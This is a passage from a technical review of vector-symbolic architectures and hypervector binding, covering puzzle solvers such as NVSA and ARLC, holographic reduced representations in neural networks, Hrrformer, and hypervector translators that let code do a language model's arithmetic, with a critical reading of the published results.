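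The distribute-three rule relies on the order of binding not affecting the product. The first two rows both give the product circle ⊗ square ⊗ triangle, which shows that they contain the same three types. Unbinding triangle and circle from this product leaves square, the type missing from the third row. NVSA also compares columns this way. The types have unrelated random vectors here, because a square isn't the sum of two other shapes.

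This trick saves a lot of time when an attribute has many values. The 3×3 layout has 511 possible arrangements of filled cells, not counting the empty panel, and a symbolic program that lists every case of the distribute three rule for them must check over 260 million. Hersche and colleagues timed such a program on 2,000 puzzles with this layout. It took 10.7 days, while NVSA's reasoner took 63 minutes with almost the same accuracy. For the 2×2 layout, which has only 15 arrangements, NVSA was slower, taking 12.6 minutes compared with 1.1 for the symbolic program.

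Only the image network learns, because the reasoner has no trainable parameters and people wrote its rules in advance. Training uses both the right answer to each puzzle and the name of the correct rule for every attribute.

### Accuracy and new combinations

NVSA averaged 88.1% on I-RAVEN, compared with 84.3% for the best purely neural model in the comparison. It scored at least 96% on five of the seven layouts, but only 54.3% on the 3×3 grid and 67.1% on a layout with a small grid inside a larger shape. The weak point seems to be the vision network rather than the reasoner, because when Hersche and colleagues trained the vision network directly on labels for the shapes, the average rose to 99.0% and the 3×3 score to 97.1%.

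They also trained the vision network on some combinations of attribute values and tested it on others. In one version, the training pictures showed any shape in the top-left corner but only triangles in other positions, and the test pictures showed the other shapes in those positions. The network scored 0% for all six pairs of attributes they tried. The algebra can express a new combination, but the combination's product vector is unrelated to the products seen in training. Training also pushes the network's output away from the vectors of the held-out combinations, because those objects never appear in the training pictures.

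An alternative is to represent an object as a sum of role–filler pairs, as in the red circle example (colour⊗red + shape⊗circle), so that two objects with the same colour have similar vectors. Hersche and colleagues tried this and also gave neighbouring sizes and shades similar vectors. Accuracy on new combinations rose to 72.0% for shade and type, 34.8% for position and shade, 29.3% for shade and size, and 15.1% for position and size. It stayed at 0% for position and type and for size and type. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

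The original product code did better with numbers of objects not seen in training. After training on panels with one or two shapes in the 2×2 layout, the network got every attribute of every shape right in 97.3% of panels with three or four. In the harder 3×3 layout, training on panels with up to four shapes gave an accuracy of 91.8% for five shapes and 67.8% for nine. Training on panels with only one shape gave 77.6% for two shapes and 0% for five or more.

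### Learning the rules: ARLC

NVSA needs someone to write down the rules. Its successor ARLC, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness, learns them from examples. ("Abductive" means that it infers the rule that best explains the rows it has seen.) In Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, every rule has the same form:

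missing panel = (c₁ ⊗ … ⊗ c₆) ⊘ (c₇ ⊗ … ⊗ c₁₂),

where ⊘ is unbinding. With numbers encoded as powers of e, this means adding six numbers and subtracting six others. Each term can be one of the two known panels in the current row (x₁ and x₂), one of five panels from the other rows (o₁ to o₅), or a neutral vector that stands for zero. The four kinds of rule all fit this template:

| Rule | Missing value |
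|---|---|
| Constant or progression | x₂ + x₂ − x₁ |
| Addition | x₁ + x₂ |
| Subtraction | x₁ − x₂ |
| Distribute three | o₁ + o₂ + o₃ − x₁ − x₂ |

ARLC learns which panel goes in which slot. Gradient descent can't make a discrete switch from one panel to another, so each slot holds a weighted mixture of all eight options, with weights that add up to 1. With five rules, twelve slots per rule and eight weights per slot, ARLC has 480 parameters. Its predecessor Learn-VRF, from *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024), had about 20,000 parameters and learned separate rules for each row.

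To solve a puzzle, ARLC applies all five rules to the first two rows and measures how well each predicts the third panel in those rows. It then combines their predictions for the last row, giving more weight to the rules that predicted better.

Two rules can fit equally well by accident. Camposampiero and colleagues give this example:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
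| Row 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 2 | ? |

Addition fits the first two rows and predicts 5. The formula for distribute three also fits, because each row adds up to 18, but it predicts 18 − 3 − 2 = 13. They doubled the template from six slots to twelve so that it could also check whether the first column has the same sum as a row, which is always true under distribute three. This check doesn't separate the two rules here, because the first column also adds up to 18. A check on the second column, which adds up to 5, would work. Still, the longer template raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 92.4%.

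That average is higher than NVSA's 88.1%, but the two aren't comparable because ARLC received the true attributes of every shape, while NVSA worked from pixels. With the better-trained vision network, NVSA reached 99.0%.

Most of ARLC's errors come from rules about position. A position rule can shift every shape one cell along, fill each cell that was full in either of two panels, or keep the cells that were full in the first panel but not in the second. These rules work on individual cells, but ARLC represents the whole arrangement as a single number, and adding these numbers doesn't combine the cells correctly. ARLC scored 80.0% on the 3×3 layout and over 98% on the four layouts without position rules.

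Camposampiero and colleagues also tested ARLC on pairs of rule and attribute that were missing from training, such as arithmetic on shades. It scored at least 98.6% on all eleven pairs, while a standard neural network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%. This is an advantage of the design, but it requires little generalisation from the learned part, because ARLC uses the same five rules for every attribute and treats every attribute as a number, so a rule learned from sizes also applies to shades.

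### Rules about position: Rel-SAR

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, addressed the position rules by adding new kinds of vector. Their system, Rel-SAR, has number vectors like those in NVSA and ARLC, and circular vectors that repeat after a fixed number of steps. If the nine cells of a grid have circular vectors with a period of nine, binding the whole grid with the vector for 1 moves every shape one cell along, and a shape in the last cell moves to the first.

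A period of two gives vectors for true and false. Binding them computes "exclusive or", since 1 + 1 wraps around to 0, and a further operation computes "and". With these operations, Rel-SAR can express the rule that a cell is full in the third panel if it is full in either of the first two.

The rules for numbers are all cases of one equation:

a·v₁ + b·v₂ + c·v₃ = r,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values in a row. Binding carries out the additions, and the coefficients become exponents.

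| Rule | a | b | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Progression | 0 | −1 | 1 | ±1 or ±2 |
| Addition | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtraction | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distribute three | 1 | 1 | 1 | same in every row |

A small network outputs candidate coefficients, and Rel-SAR checks whether they give the same r each time. It then solves the equation for the missing v₃. The equation is more compact than ARLC's template, but Sun and colleagues still chose its form and decided which attributes need numbers, cycles or logic.

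Rel-SAR also changes the vision network to produce sums of role–filler pairs, so the system can unbind one attribute at a time and compare it with a short codebook instead of searching 6,600 products. The vision codebook contains unrelated random vectors, which can't be added as numbers, so Rel-SAR uses the similarities from this comparison as weights on a second codebook of number vectors and passes the weighted sum to the reasoner.

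### Longer rows and larger numbers

I-RAVEN puzzles have three panels per row and at most ten values for most attributes. *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) introduced I-RAVEN-X, which has ten panels per row and up to 1,000 values per attribute. Each I-RAVEN-X panel has one shape with three attributes, and the solver receives the attributes as numbers, not pictures. Under the addition rule, the last number in a row is the sum of the other nine.

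For this test, ARLC's template grew from 12 slots to 22, so Hersche and colleagues had to learn its weights again on rows of ten. They trained ARLC with 50 values and then replaced the codebook with a longer one, so the larger numbers required no further training. The experiment therefore tests whether ARLC generalises to larger numbers, but not whether it generalises to longer rows.

They compared a version with learned weights, a version with weights set by hand, and the language model GPT-4:

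| | I-RAVEN | 10 panels, 50 values | 10 panels, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLC, learned: all puzzles | 98.4 | 95.0 | 90.6 |
| ARLC, learned: arithmetic | 99.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| ARLC, set by hand: all puzzles | 97.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| ARLC, set by hand: arithmetic | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4: all puzzles | 93.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4: arithmetic | 73.6 | 30.4 | 8.4 |

The hand-set version shows that the template and the vectors are good enough for the task. The learned weights only approximate the right rule, and the approximation gets worse as the numbers grow.

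Even the hand-set version may not distinguish all 1,000 values. With blocks of 256 components, eᵛ repeats after at most 256 steps, so 5 and 261 have the same vector. If the block length stayed at 256, ARLC was adding modulo 256. It could still solve nearly every puzzle, because it only has to choose between two candidate values for each attribute.

Poor arithmetic is also hard to see in the scores for all puzzles. Two of the three attributes can follow the arithmetic rule, and if each does so a quarter of the time, 56% of puzzles contain no arithmetic. A solver that handled every other rule perfectly but guessed on arithmetic would have to choose between two candidates in the 38% of puzzles with one arithmetic attribute, and among four in the 6% with two. It would score about 77% overall, almost exactly GPT-4's 76.6% with 1,000 values.

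### Distractors and blurred values

Giving a reasoner the true attributes is unrealistic, because a real vision system also picks up irrelevant features and its readings are sometimes uncertain. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues simulated both problems in I-RAVEN-X (*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, 2025). They added up to ten random attributes to every panel for the language models, and up to 300 for ARLC. They also replaced each value with probabilities over three neighbouring values, such as 21% for 916, 53% for 917 and 26% for 918.

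To cope with the distractors, they changed how ARLC combines its attributes. ARLC already calculates how well each rule fits an attribute in the first two rows, which gives a probability p(s) for each rule s. The new version divides the attribute's contribution to the final score by the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s).

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when one rule dominates. A random attribute fits no rule in particular. If all five rules are equally likely, then H = 1.61 and the attribute gets a weight of 1/1.61 = 0.62. If one rule has a probability of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, then H = 0.22 and the weight is about 4.5. Three real attributes like this would together weigh 13.4, compared with 6.2 for ten distractors, whereas without the weighting the distractors would outweigh them ten to three.

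In a test with 1,000 values and ten distractors, the weighting raised ARLC's average accuracy from 89.5% to 92.6% when the training data were clean, and from 76.9% to 86.0% when the training data had distractors too. With 300 distractors, the average was still 83.1%.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, two language models that reason at length before they answer. From I-RAVEN to the hardest shared version of I-RAVEN-X, o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, R1 from 80.6% to 23.2% and ARLC from 98.6% to 88.0%. Random guessing would give 12.5%. The results for the separate changes show where the losses came from (for ARLC on I-RAVEN-X, the table gives the best and the average of five training runs):

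| | o3-mini | R1 | ARLC, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 86.6 | 80.6 | 98.6 |
| 10 panels, 100 values | 77.6 | 84.0 | 100.0 / 96.9 |
| 10 panels, 1,000 values | 81.0 | 82.8 | 98.3 / 93.2 |
| … with 10 distractors | 69.8 | 77.0 | 98.8 / 92.6 |
| … with blurred values | 75.6 | 63.0 | 85.3 / 83.9 |
| … with both | 17.0 | 23.2 | 88.0 / 82.9 |

Longer rows and larger numbers made little difference to the language models' total scores, and R1's improved slightly. Most of the drop in scores came when the two forms of simulated uncertainty, distractors and blurring, were combined. Distractors alone lowered o3-mini's score by 11.2 points and blurring alone by 5.4, but together they lowered it by 64. For R1, the corresponding losses were 5.8, 19.8 and 59.6 points.

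The models may still have done the arithmetic poorly before the uncertainty was added, because a score around 80% is possible with very little arithmetic, as the estimate of 77% shows. Camposampiero and colleagues report that, with 1,000 values, o3-mini got 60.8% of arithmetic attributes right and GPT-4 got 8.4%. But GPT-4 had to produce the number itself, while o3-mini chose among eight candidates that together contain only two values for each attribute, so guessing would give 50%.

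The combination may be so damaging because it makes the input much longer. A puzzle has 29 known panels and eight candidates, each with three attributes, for a total of 111 values. Ten distractors per panel raise this to 481. Blurring replaces each value with three possible values and their probabilities, so if it covers the distractors too, the prompt contains 1,443 value-probability pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the longer prompts may impair the models' reasoning.

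Both models were limited to 25,000 reasoning tokens, which probably lowered o3-mini's score. A run without a readable answer counted as a choice of the first candidate. In the combined condition, o3-mini used about 18,500 tokens on average, so many runs may have hit the limit. At a higher effort setting, it used about 53,600 tokens and scored 31.0%. The limit is a less likely explanation for R1's score, since R1 used only about 7,100 tokens.

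The blurring is also milder than real uncertainty. The true value always has a probability above 50%, so a solver that picks the most probable value recovers the original puzzle exactly. ARLC doesn't do this, and its average accuracy falls from 93.2% to 83.9%, partly because the uncertainty accumulates in long sums. The true value has a probability of about 0.755 on average, so the chance that nine values are all correct is about 8%. With a real vision network, the most probable value would sometimes be wrong, and keeping the whole distribution might then help. I-RAVEN-X can't test this because it contains no images.

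ARLC's 88.0% is the best of five runs, and the average of 82.9% is a fairer figure. That is still far above both language models' scores, but ARLC had large advantages. Its designers knew the four rules, chose a template that can express them and trained ARLC on this kind of puzzle. The language models received only a general instruction to complete the matrix, with no examples. A short conventional program could take the most probable values, test the four rules on the first two rows and ignore any attribute that fits none of them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a specialised reasoner can tolerate noisy inputs, but weak evidence that hypervectors account for ARLC's higher accuracy.

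Both language models date from January 2025, so the results don't show how models from 2026 would perform. Camposampiero and colleagues also point out that ARLC, unlike a language model, can't transfer directly to other kinds of problems.

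## Hypervector binding inside networks trained by gradient descent

NVSA binds vectors that its designers chose, and ARLC trains only the 480 weights that select what to bind. Binding can also be a layer in a larger network, applied to vectors that the network produces. Gradient descent then has to train the network through the binding operation, and unbinding has to work on vectors that are no longer random. Most attempts use Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRRs), which bind by circular convolution.

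### Why unbinding amplifies noise

The discrete Fourier transform F turns circular convolution, with its sums along wrapped-around diagonals, into ordinary multiplication. It rewrites a vector of D numbers as D frequency components, and each component of a⊗b is the product of the matching components of a and b:

F(a⊗b)ⱼ = F(a)ⱼ · F(b)ⱼ.

With a fast Fourier transform, this takes on the order of D log D steps instead of D², which Plate found to be faster for vectors with more than 32 entries.

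Division undoes multiplication, so the exact inverse of a has the components 1/F(a)ⱼ. This works perfectly for a single pair. If the memory also contains a second pair, t = a⊗b + c⊗d, then unbinding a gives

F(a⁻¹⊗t)ⱼ = F(b)ⱼ + F(c)ⱼF(d)ⱼ / F(a)ⱼ.

The first term is the answer and the second is crosstalk. If F(a)ⱼ is 0.01, the crosstalk at that frequency becomes 100 times larger.

Plate therefore preferred an approximate inverse, a*, which keeps the first entry of a and reverses the order of the rest. Its Fourier components have the same magnitudes as those of a but opposite angles. At a frequency where a has magnitude r, using a* multiplies the answer by r² and the crosstalk by r. Small magnitudes therefore don't amplify the crosstalk, but they almost remove those frequencies from the answer. If every magnitude is 1, a is what Plate called a unitary vector, and the approximate inverse equals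 the exact one.

Two dimensions are enough to see the difference, because the Fourier components are then just the sum and the difference of the two entries. Take a = (0.5, 0.6), with components 1.1 and −0.1, and b = (1, 0.2). Their convolution is (0.62, 0.70). Suppose that other items in the memory add (0.05, −0.05) to whatever a and b produce:

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.20 |
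| Recovered with the exact inverse | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Recovered with the approximate inverse | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Recovered after setting a's components to 1 and −1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The exact inverse increases an error of 0.05 to 0.5. The approximate inverse loses the difference between the entries. In the last row, a has become (0, 1), so binding swaps the entries and the error stays at 0.05.

Random vectors often have small frequency components. A vector of 1,000 normally distributed entries has about 500 separate frequencies, and if r² averages 1, the smallest r² is typically around 1/500. If the memory holds one other pair, exact unbinding produces about as much noise at that frequency alone as there is signal in the whole vector.

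Division also causes a problem in training because the slope of 1/x is −1/x², so a component of 0.05 gives a slope of −400. Binding without division is much safer. Plate showed that the gradient for one input is the error signal convolved with the approximate inverse of the other, which requires no division.

### The unit-magnitude projection

Neural networks have used HRRs since Plate's 1992 recurrent network, and *Multi-label Learning with Random Circular Vectors* (2024) lists several later examples. But Ganesan, Gao and colleagues point out in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) that earlier work had trained through bindings of only two vectors at a time and had not used unbinding. When they tried the full set of operations on a harder task, the networks did no better than random guessing.

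Their remedy is a projection that keeps the angle of every Fourier component and sets its magnitude to 1:

π(x) = F⁻¹(…, F(x)ⱼ / |F(x)ⱼ|, …).

To measure the effect, they added up many bound pairs and checked whether a given pair was in the sum. The response should be about 1 if the pair is present and 0 if it isn't. With ordinary random vectors, they had difficulty using more than ten pairs. With the projection, responses stayed near these values for up to 100 times as many pairs, including in a test with 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions.

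That figure describes average responses, and individual responses are much noisier. In a stricter test, the system had to pick the right vector from as many distractors as there were stored pairs, with an error rate of at most 3%. The projected vectors did about as well as the best of the other binding methods, while the unprojected ones did worst.

The hundredfold gain is probably relative to the exact inverse. For random vectors, the approximate inverse adds about as much noise as one extra pair would, so with ten pairs the projection should raise the cosine with the right answer only from 0.30 to 0.32.

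### Predicting thousands of labels

The harder task was to assign labels to documents or products when there are up to 670,091 possible labels and each item has only a few. A standard network has one output per label. Ganesan and colleagues gave each label a fixed random vector c and had the network output a single vector ŝ with 400 or 3,000 entries. Two more fixed vectors, p and m, stand for "present" and "missing". The ideal output would be

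s = p⊗(sum of present labels) + m⊗(sum of missing labels).

Training the network to match s directly failed, which Ganesan and colleagues attribute to the noise in s. They used this loss instead, where both sums run over the labels that are present:

loss = Σ (1 − cos(p*⊗ŝ, c)) + cos(m*⊗ŝ, Σ c).

The first term rewards the network if unbinding p reveals the right labels. The second penalises it if those labels also appear among the missing ones. The table shows how often the top-ranked label was correct, in per cent:

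| Dataset | Labels | Standard output layer | HRR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediamill | 101 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| Bibtex | 159 | 46.4 | 60.3 |
| Delicious | 983 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| EURLex-4K | 3,993 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| Amazon-13K | 13,330 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Delicious-200K | 205,443 | 21.8 | 44.9 |
| Amazon-670K | 670,091 | 34.6 | 19.9 |

The HRR version did better on six of the eight datasets but clearly worse on the one with the most labels. On a score that gives more weight to rare labels, it did worse on six datasets. It shrank the output layer for Amazon-670K by 99.55% and made that part of training 6.3 times faster, but training was slower on the four datasets with the fewest labels.

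It isn't clear how much of this is due to binding. Since p is fixed and unitary, unbinding it only rotates the network's output, and the last layer can learn to compensate for a rotation. So the first term of the loss effectively trains the output to point towards the right random label vectors. The second term is close to zero if the first is small, because binding with unrelated vectors makes the two views of the output nearly orthogonal. The experiments don't include a version with random label vectors but no binding, which would have settled the question.

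The failure without the projection is also partly unexplained. The code that Ganesan and colleagues print uses the approximate inverse, which doesn't divide by a's components. If the failed runs used it too, division by small components can't have caused the failure.

### Hrrformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, gives each token in a sequence a query, a key and a value. Its attention layers score every query against every key and turn the scores into weights. The output for each token is the weighted sum of all the values. A sequence of T tokens requires T² comparisons, so long sequences take a lot of computation.

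Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, replaced these comparisons with binding. Their Hrrformer first bundles all the key–value pairs into one vector:

β = k₁⊗v₁ + k₂⊗v₂ + … + k_T⊗v_T.

It then unbinds each token's query from β and calculates the cosine between the result and that token's value. A softmax converts the cosines into positive weights w₁, …, w_T that add up to 1. The output for token t is wₜvₜ. For vectors of length H, time grows as T·H log H and memory as T·H, so doubling the sequence length doubles both instead of quadrupling them.

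Alam and colleagues tested it on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Every model in their comparison failed the hardest task, so the averages cover the other five:

| | Average accuracy | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 54.39 | 200 |
| F-Net | 54.42 | 200 |
| H-Transformer-1D | 61.41 | 200 |
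| Luna-256 | 61.95 | 200 |
| Hrrformer, one layer | 59.97 | 20 |
| Hrrformer, several layers | 60.83 | 20 |

Hrrformer with one layer processed examples 28 times as fast as Luna-256 and used 79% less memory, but Luna-256 had six layers in that test. The multi-layer Hrrformer was only 10 times as fast as Luna-256. The headline claim that Hrrformer trains up to 280 times faster comes from multiplying the 28-fold speedup by the tenfold reduction in passes through the data.

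They also trained models to detect malicious programs from their raw bytes. Hrrformer reached 91.03% accuracy on sequences of 16,384 bytes, the best result in the comparison. The standard transformer ran out of memory at half that length. Only Hrrformer and F-Net, which was faster but less accurate, could handle 131,072 bytes.

These are good results for speed, but Hrrformer only multiplies each token's own value by a single number in each of the layer's parallel "heads", whereas attention in a transformer lets a token receive the content of another token. This scaling may be enough for classification, where a later step averages over all tokens, but it looks like a serious handicap for tasks that require copying information from one position to another.

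The weights are also nearly uniform. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. This ratio is too small to single out one token among thousands, although Alam and colleagues report that rescaling the scores made no meaningful difference.

β also cannot work as a memory for individual pairs at these lengths. In the malware test, each head had 32 dimensions and had to store up to 131,072 pairs. With random vectors, even at 16,384 pairs, the retrieved vector would have a cosine of about 0.008 with the right value, compared with chance variation of about 0.18. Using the unbound vectors directly gave accuracy at the level of random guessing. Alam and colleagues argue that the softmax removes the noise because it ignores any constant added to all the scores, but noise of similar size is not constant. More likely, training turns β into a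 useful summary of the whole sequence.

### Binding without the Fourier transform

*A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Alam, Oberle and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Fourier transform with the Hadamard transform, which multiplies a vector by a matrix of +1s and −1s. Applying this transform to the inputs first makes all the transforms cancel out, leaving a method called HLB that binds by component-wise multiplication, x⊙y, and unbinds by component-wise division. The computation required is proportional to the vector dimension D.

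For bipolar vectors this matches the binding in the first section, since dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it. HLB also allows other values, but they must stay away from zero, so it draws each entry from one of two narrow normal distributions, centred on −μ and μ. With μ = 1 and 256 dimensions, the centres are 16 standard deviations from zero, so the vectors are almost bipolar.

One test used binding to hide images from an untrusted server. The user binds each image to a secret random vector, the server runs most of the network, and the user unbinds the result. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 58.8% with HLB, 48.8% with HRRs and 57.8% with plain bipolar vectors, so the much older bipolar method already achieved most of HLB's gain over HRRs, which bind by convolution. HLB also had the best scores on all eight multi-label datasets. On EURLex-4K, it scored 77.9, compared with 77.2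 for HRRs and 71.1 for bipolar vectors. The HRR scores match those Ganesan and colleagues had published, so that comparison includes their projection.

Division by small numbers is a better explanation for the instability that Alam and colleagues attribute to the Fourier transform's irrational multiplications of complex numbers. Those multiplications seem unlikely to be the main problem, because *CAT* (2025), which uses the same transform in a different kind of attention layer, describes the transform's rounding errors as typically insignificant compared with other noise in training. HLB still divides, but in both of its deep-learning tests the divisor was a fixed random vector, so the tests don't show whether HLB stays stable when dividing by learned vectors.

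### What later work kept and dropped

Several recent systems build unit magnitude into the representation. *Robust Reasoning and Learning with Brain-Inspired Representations under Hardware-Induced Nonlinearities* (2026) describes vectors whose components are complex numbers of the form e^(iθ), which always have magnitude 1. Binding adds the angles, and unbinding subtracts them. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) notes that this representation also avoids the Fourier transform, because the vectors are already in the frequency domain. The idea already appears in Plate's work from 2003.

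Convolution ignores the order of its inputs, which *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) still describes as a weakness for representing hierarchies. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) addresses this by replacing each complex number with a small unitary matrix. Matrix multiplication depends on order, and a unitary matrix is always safe to invert.

Plate's real-valued vectors are also still used. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) uses them with an approximate inverse in a solver for visual puzzles. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) mixes the inputs of several tasks so that one network can process them together. It binds with circular convolution but unbinds with a trained matrix.

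Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, trained a network without labels to describe images as sums of role–filler pairs. The roles are fixed random vectors. The system unbinds each role with the approximate inverse, removes noise with a small network, and then applies cleanup with a learned codebook. It averaged 0.68 over four datasets on a measure of whether each role captures just one property of the image, such as shape or colour, against 0.65 for the next best method. It does not use the unit-magnitude projection.

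CAT and *Vision Transformers are Circulant Attention Learners* (2025) also use the convolution, but they use it to mix information along a sequence or across an image with less computation than standard attention, not to attach a value to a role.

There is no clear public example of a large language model with an HRR layer, although the companies behind the strongest models don't publish their full architectures. The closest case is an experiment in *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, where a transformer with binding-based attention did better than a plain transformer at language modelling. *Attention as Binding* (2025) argues that standard attention already works like a soft form of binding and unbinding, which is an interpretation of existing models rather than a new layer.

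### What training does to the algebra

Circular convolution is commutative and associative, and it distributes over addition, for any vectors, trained or not. Ganesan and colleagues rely on this to compute the sum of the missing labels by subtracting the sum of the present labels from the sum of all labels.

Low noise depends on the values in the vectors, and training with an ordinary loss function does not preserve the values needed. A gradient step on the entries of a unitary vector will usually move its Fourier magnitudes away from 1. When Ganesan and colleagues let training change the label vectors, they had to apply the projection throughout, and without it accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Learning the angles of complex components avoids the problem, because changing an angle does not affect the magnitude.

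Neither method keeps vectors nearly orthogonal. Two vectors can both have unit magnitudes and be identical. Training tends to give similar items similar vectors, and their crosstalk then no longer behaves like independent noise.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues used penalties to push the learned vectors towards the mean, variance and length of random ones. The mean stayed near zero, but the variance drifted. They calculate that this drift is harmless because the signal-to-noise ratio with m pairs is about 1/m whatever the variance. But the penalties don't control the Fourier magnitudes. A pure cosine wave can have the right mean, variance and length but only one active frequency, so binding another vector with it would erase that vector's components at all other frequencies. Their system avoids this because it unbinds only the fixed random roles.

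Freezing the vectors is the simplest protection, and it may barely reduce accuracy. On Wiki10-31K, a network with 3,000 outputs got 58.5% of its top five labels right with fixed label vectors and 58.2% with trained ones. But frozen random vectors are unrelated to one another, so any similarity between items has to come from the rest of the network.

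## Translating language-model states into hypervectors and back

Fixed hypervectors can be attached to a trained network without changing its weights. Only a translator between the network's internal vectors and the hypervectors needs training. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, built a translator that works in both directions, so that ordinary code can do a language model's arithmetic. The *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) translates only from a model's internal vectors to hypervectors, to find out which concepts the internal vectors represent.

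### One arithmetic problem

Dhanraj and Eliasmith used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Between layers, the model represents each token by a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An example question is "What is 920 mod 895?", where "mod" means the remainder after division.

Just before layer 17, the system copies the hidden state of the last token and multiplies it by a trained matrix, the encoder. The result has 2,048 components and should be close to

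x = n₁⊗(hundreds⊗9 + tens⊗2 + ones⊗0) + n₂⊗(hundreds⊗8 + tens⊗9 + ones⊗5) + type⊗modulo.

The binding operation is Plate's circular convolution. The vectors n₁ and n₂ are roles for the first and second number, and the digits are represented by powers of a single unitary vector, much like the numbers in NVSA.

The system first unbinds "type" and compares the result with the vectors for eight problem types. For this question, the dot product is 1.03 with modulo and at most 0.07 with any other type. Because the highest value is above 0.8, the system then unbinds the six digits. For example, unbinding n₁ and then "hundreds" should give a vector closest to 9. The sum has seven terms, so a perfect encoding would give a cosine of about 0.38 with the right digit, compared with chance variation of about 0.02.

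A Python function then computes the answer, 25, and the system encodes it as a new hypervector. A second trained matrix, the decoder, converts the hypervector into 4,096 numbers. The system averages these with the old hidden state and uses the result as the new hidden state. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model should predict "25" as the next token. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so the tasks use numbers of at most three digits and keep only the last three digits of larger results.

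The encoder is easy to train because a program generates each question together with its correct hypervector. The decoder first learns to reconstruct hidden states from the encoder's output. But hidden states at this point normally represent the question, and the system has to insert an answer, so the decoder is trained a second time to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

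Layer 17 gave the lowest encoding error. In earlier layers, the last token's representation doesn't yet contain enough information from the rest of the question. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that in later layers, information about the question becomes mixed with intermediate results.

The hypervectors only carry seven items from the model to the Python function and do no arithmetic, unlike those in NVSA. Ordinary linear classifiers could carry the same items. Every target is a sum of seven vectors from a fixed list of 68. The list has one vector for each possible digit in each place of each number, and one for each problem type. The linear map that predicts these sums with the least squared error is the one that best predicts 68 yes/no facts, such as "the first number has 9 hundreds", followed by a fixed matrix. The hypervectors therefore can't extract anything that plain linear predictors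 would miss. Their advantage is convenience, since one fixed-length vector holds the whole problem.

### Scores and baselines

The system trained on eight kinds of problem. Dhanraj and Eliasmith compared it with Llama on its own and with two common ways to improve a model. Chain of thought asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the latest version of the paper:

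| Task | Hypervector system | Llama alone | Chain of thought | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| Least common multiple | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
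| Bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| **Average of the eight** | **90.4** | **17.6** | **30.8** | **20.7** |

According to the abstract, the system solves 15.4 times as many problems as chain of thought and LoRA. That figure is an average of the per-task ratios, and it is high mainly because the baselines score very low on a few tasks. On XOR, for example, the system scores 99.4 and chain of thought scores 1.1, a ratio of about 90. The system's average score is 2.9 times that of chain of thought and 4.4 times that of LoRA.

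The chain-of-thought and LoRA baselines could probably both do better. The chain-of-thought prompts contained no examples, while the prompts for the other methods included two solved problems of the same type. LoRA trained for one pass through the data, whereas the encoder and decoder had 1,000 passes before the decoder's final round. LoRA's score also depends on the set-up. It was 18.3% on modulo in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), and 51.5% in the latest one. The earlier version also includes a chain-of-thought error on an easy sum, in which the model added 601 and 106, wrote that 601 has one ten, and got 717.

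A more natural comparison would be with a model that writes the calculation as text and lets a program evaluate it, as current models routinely do. Dhanraj and Eliasmith don't test this. Since Python always gets the sum right, their scores mainly measure how well the system translates the question and the answer.

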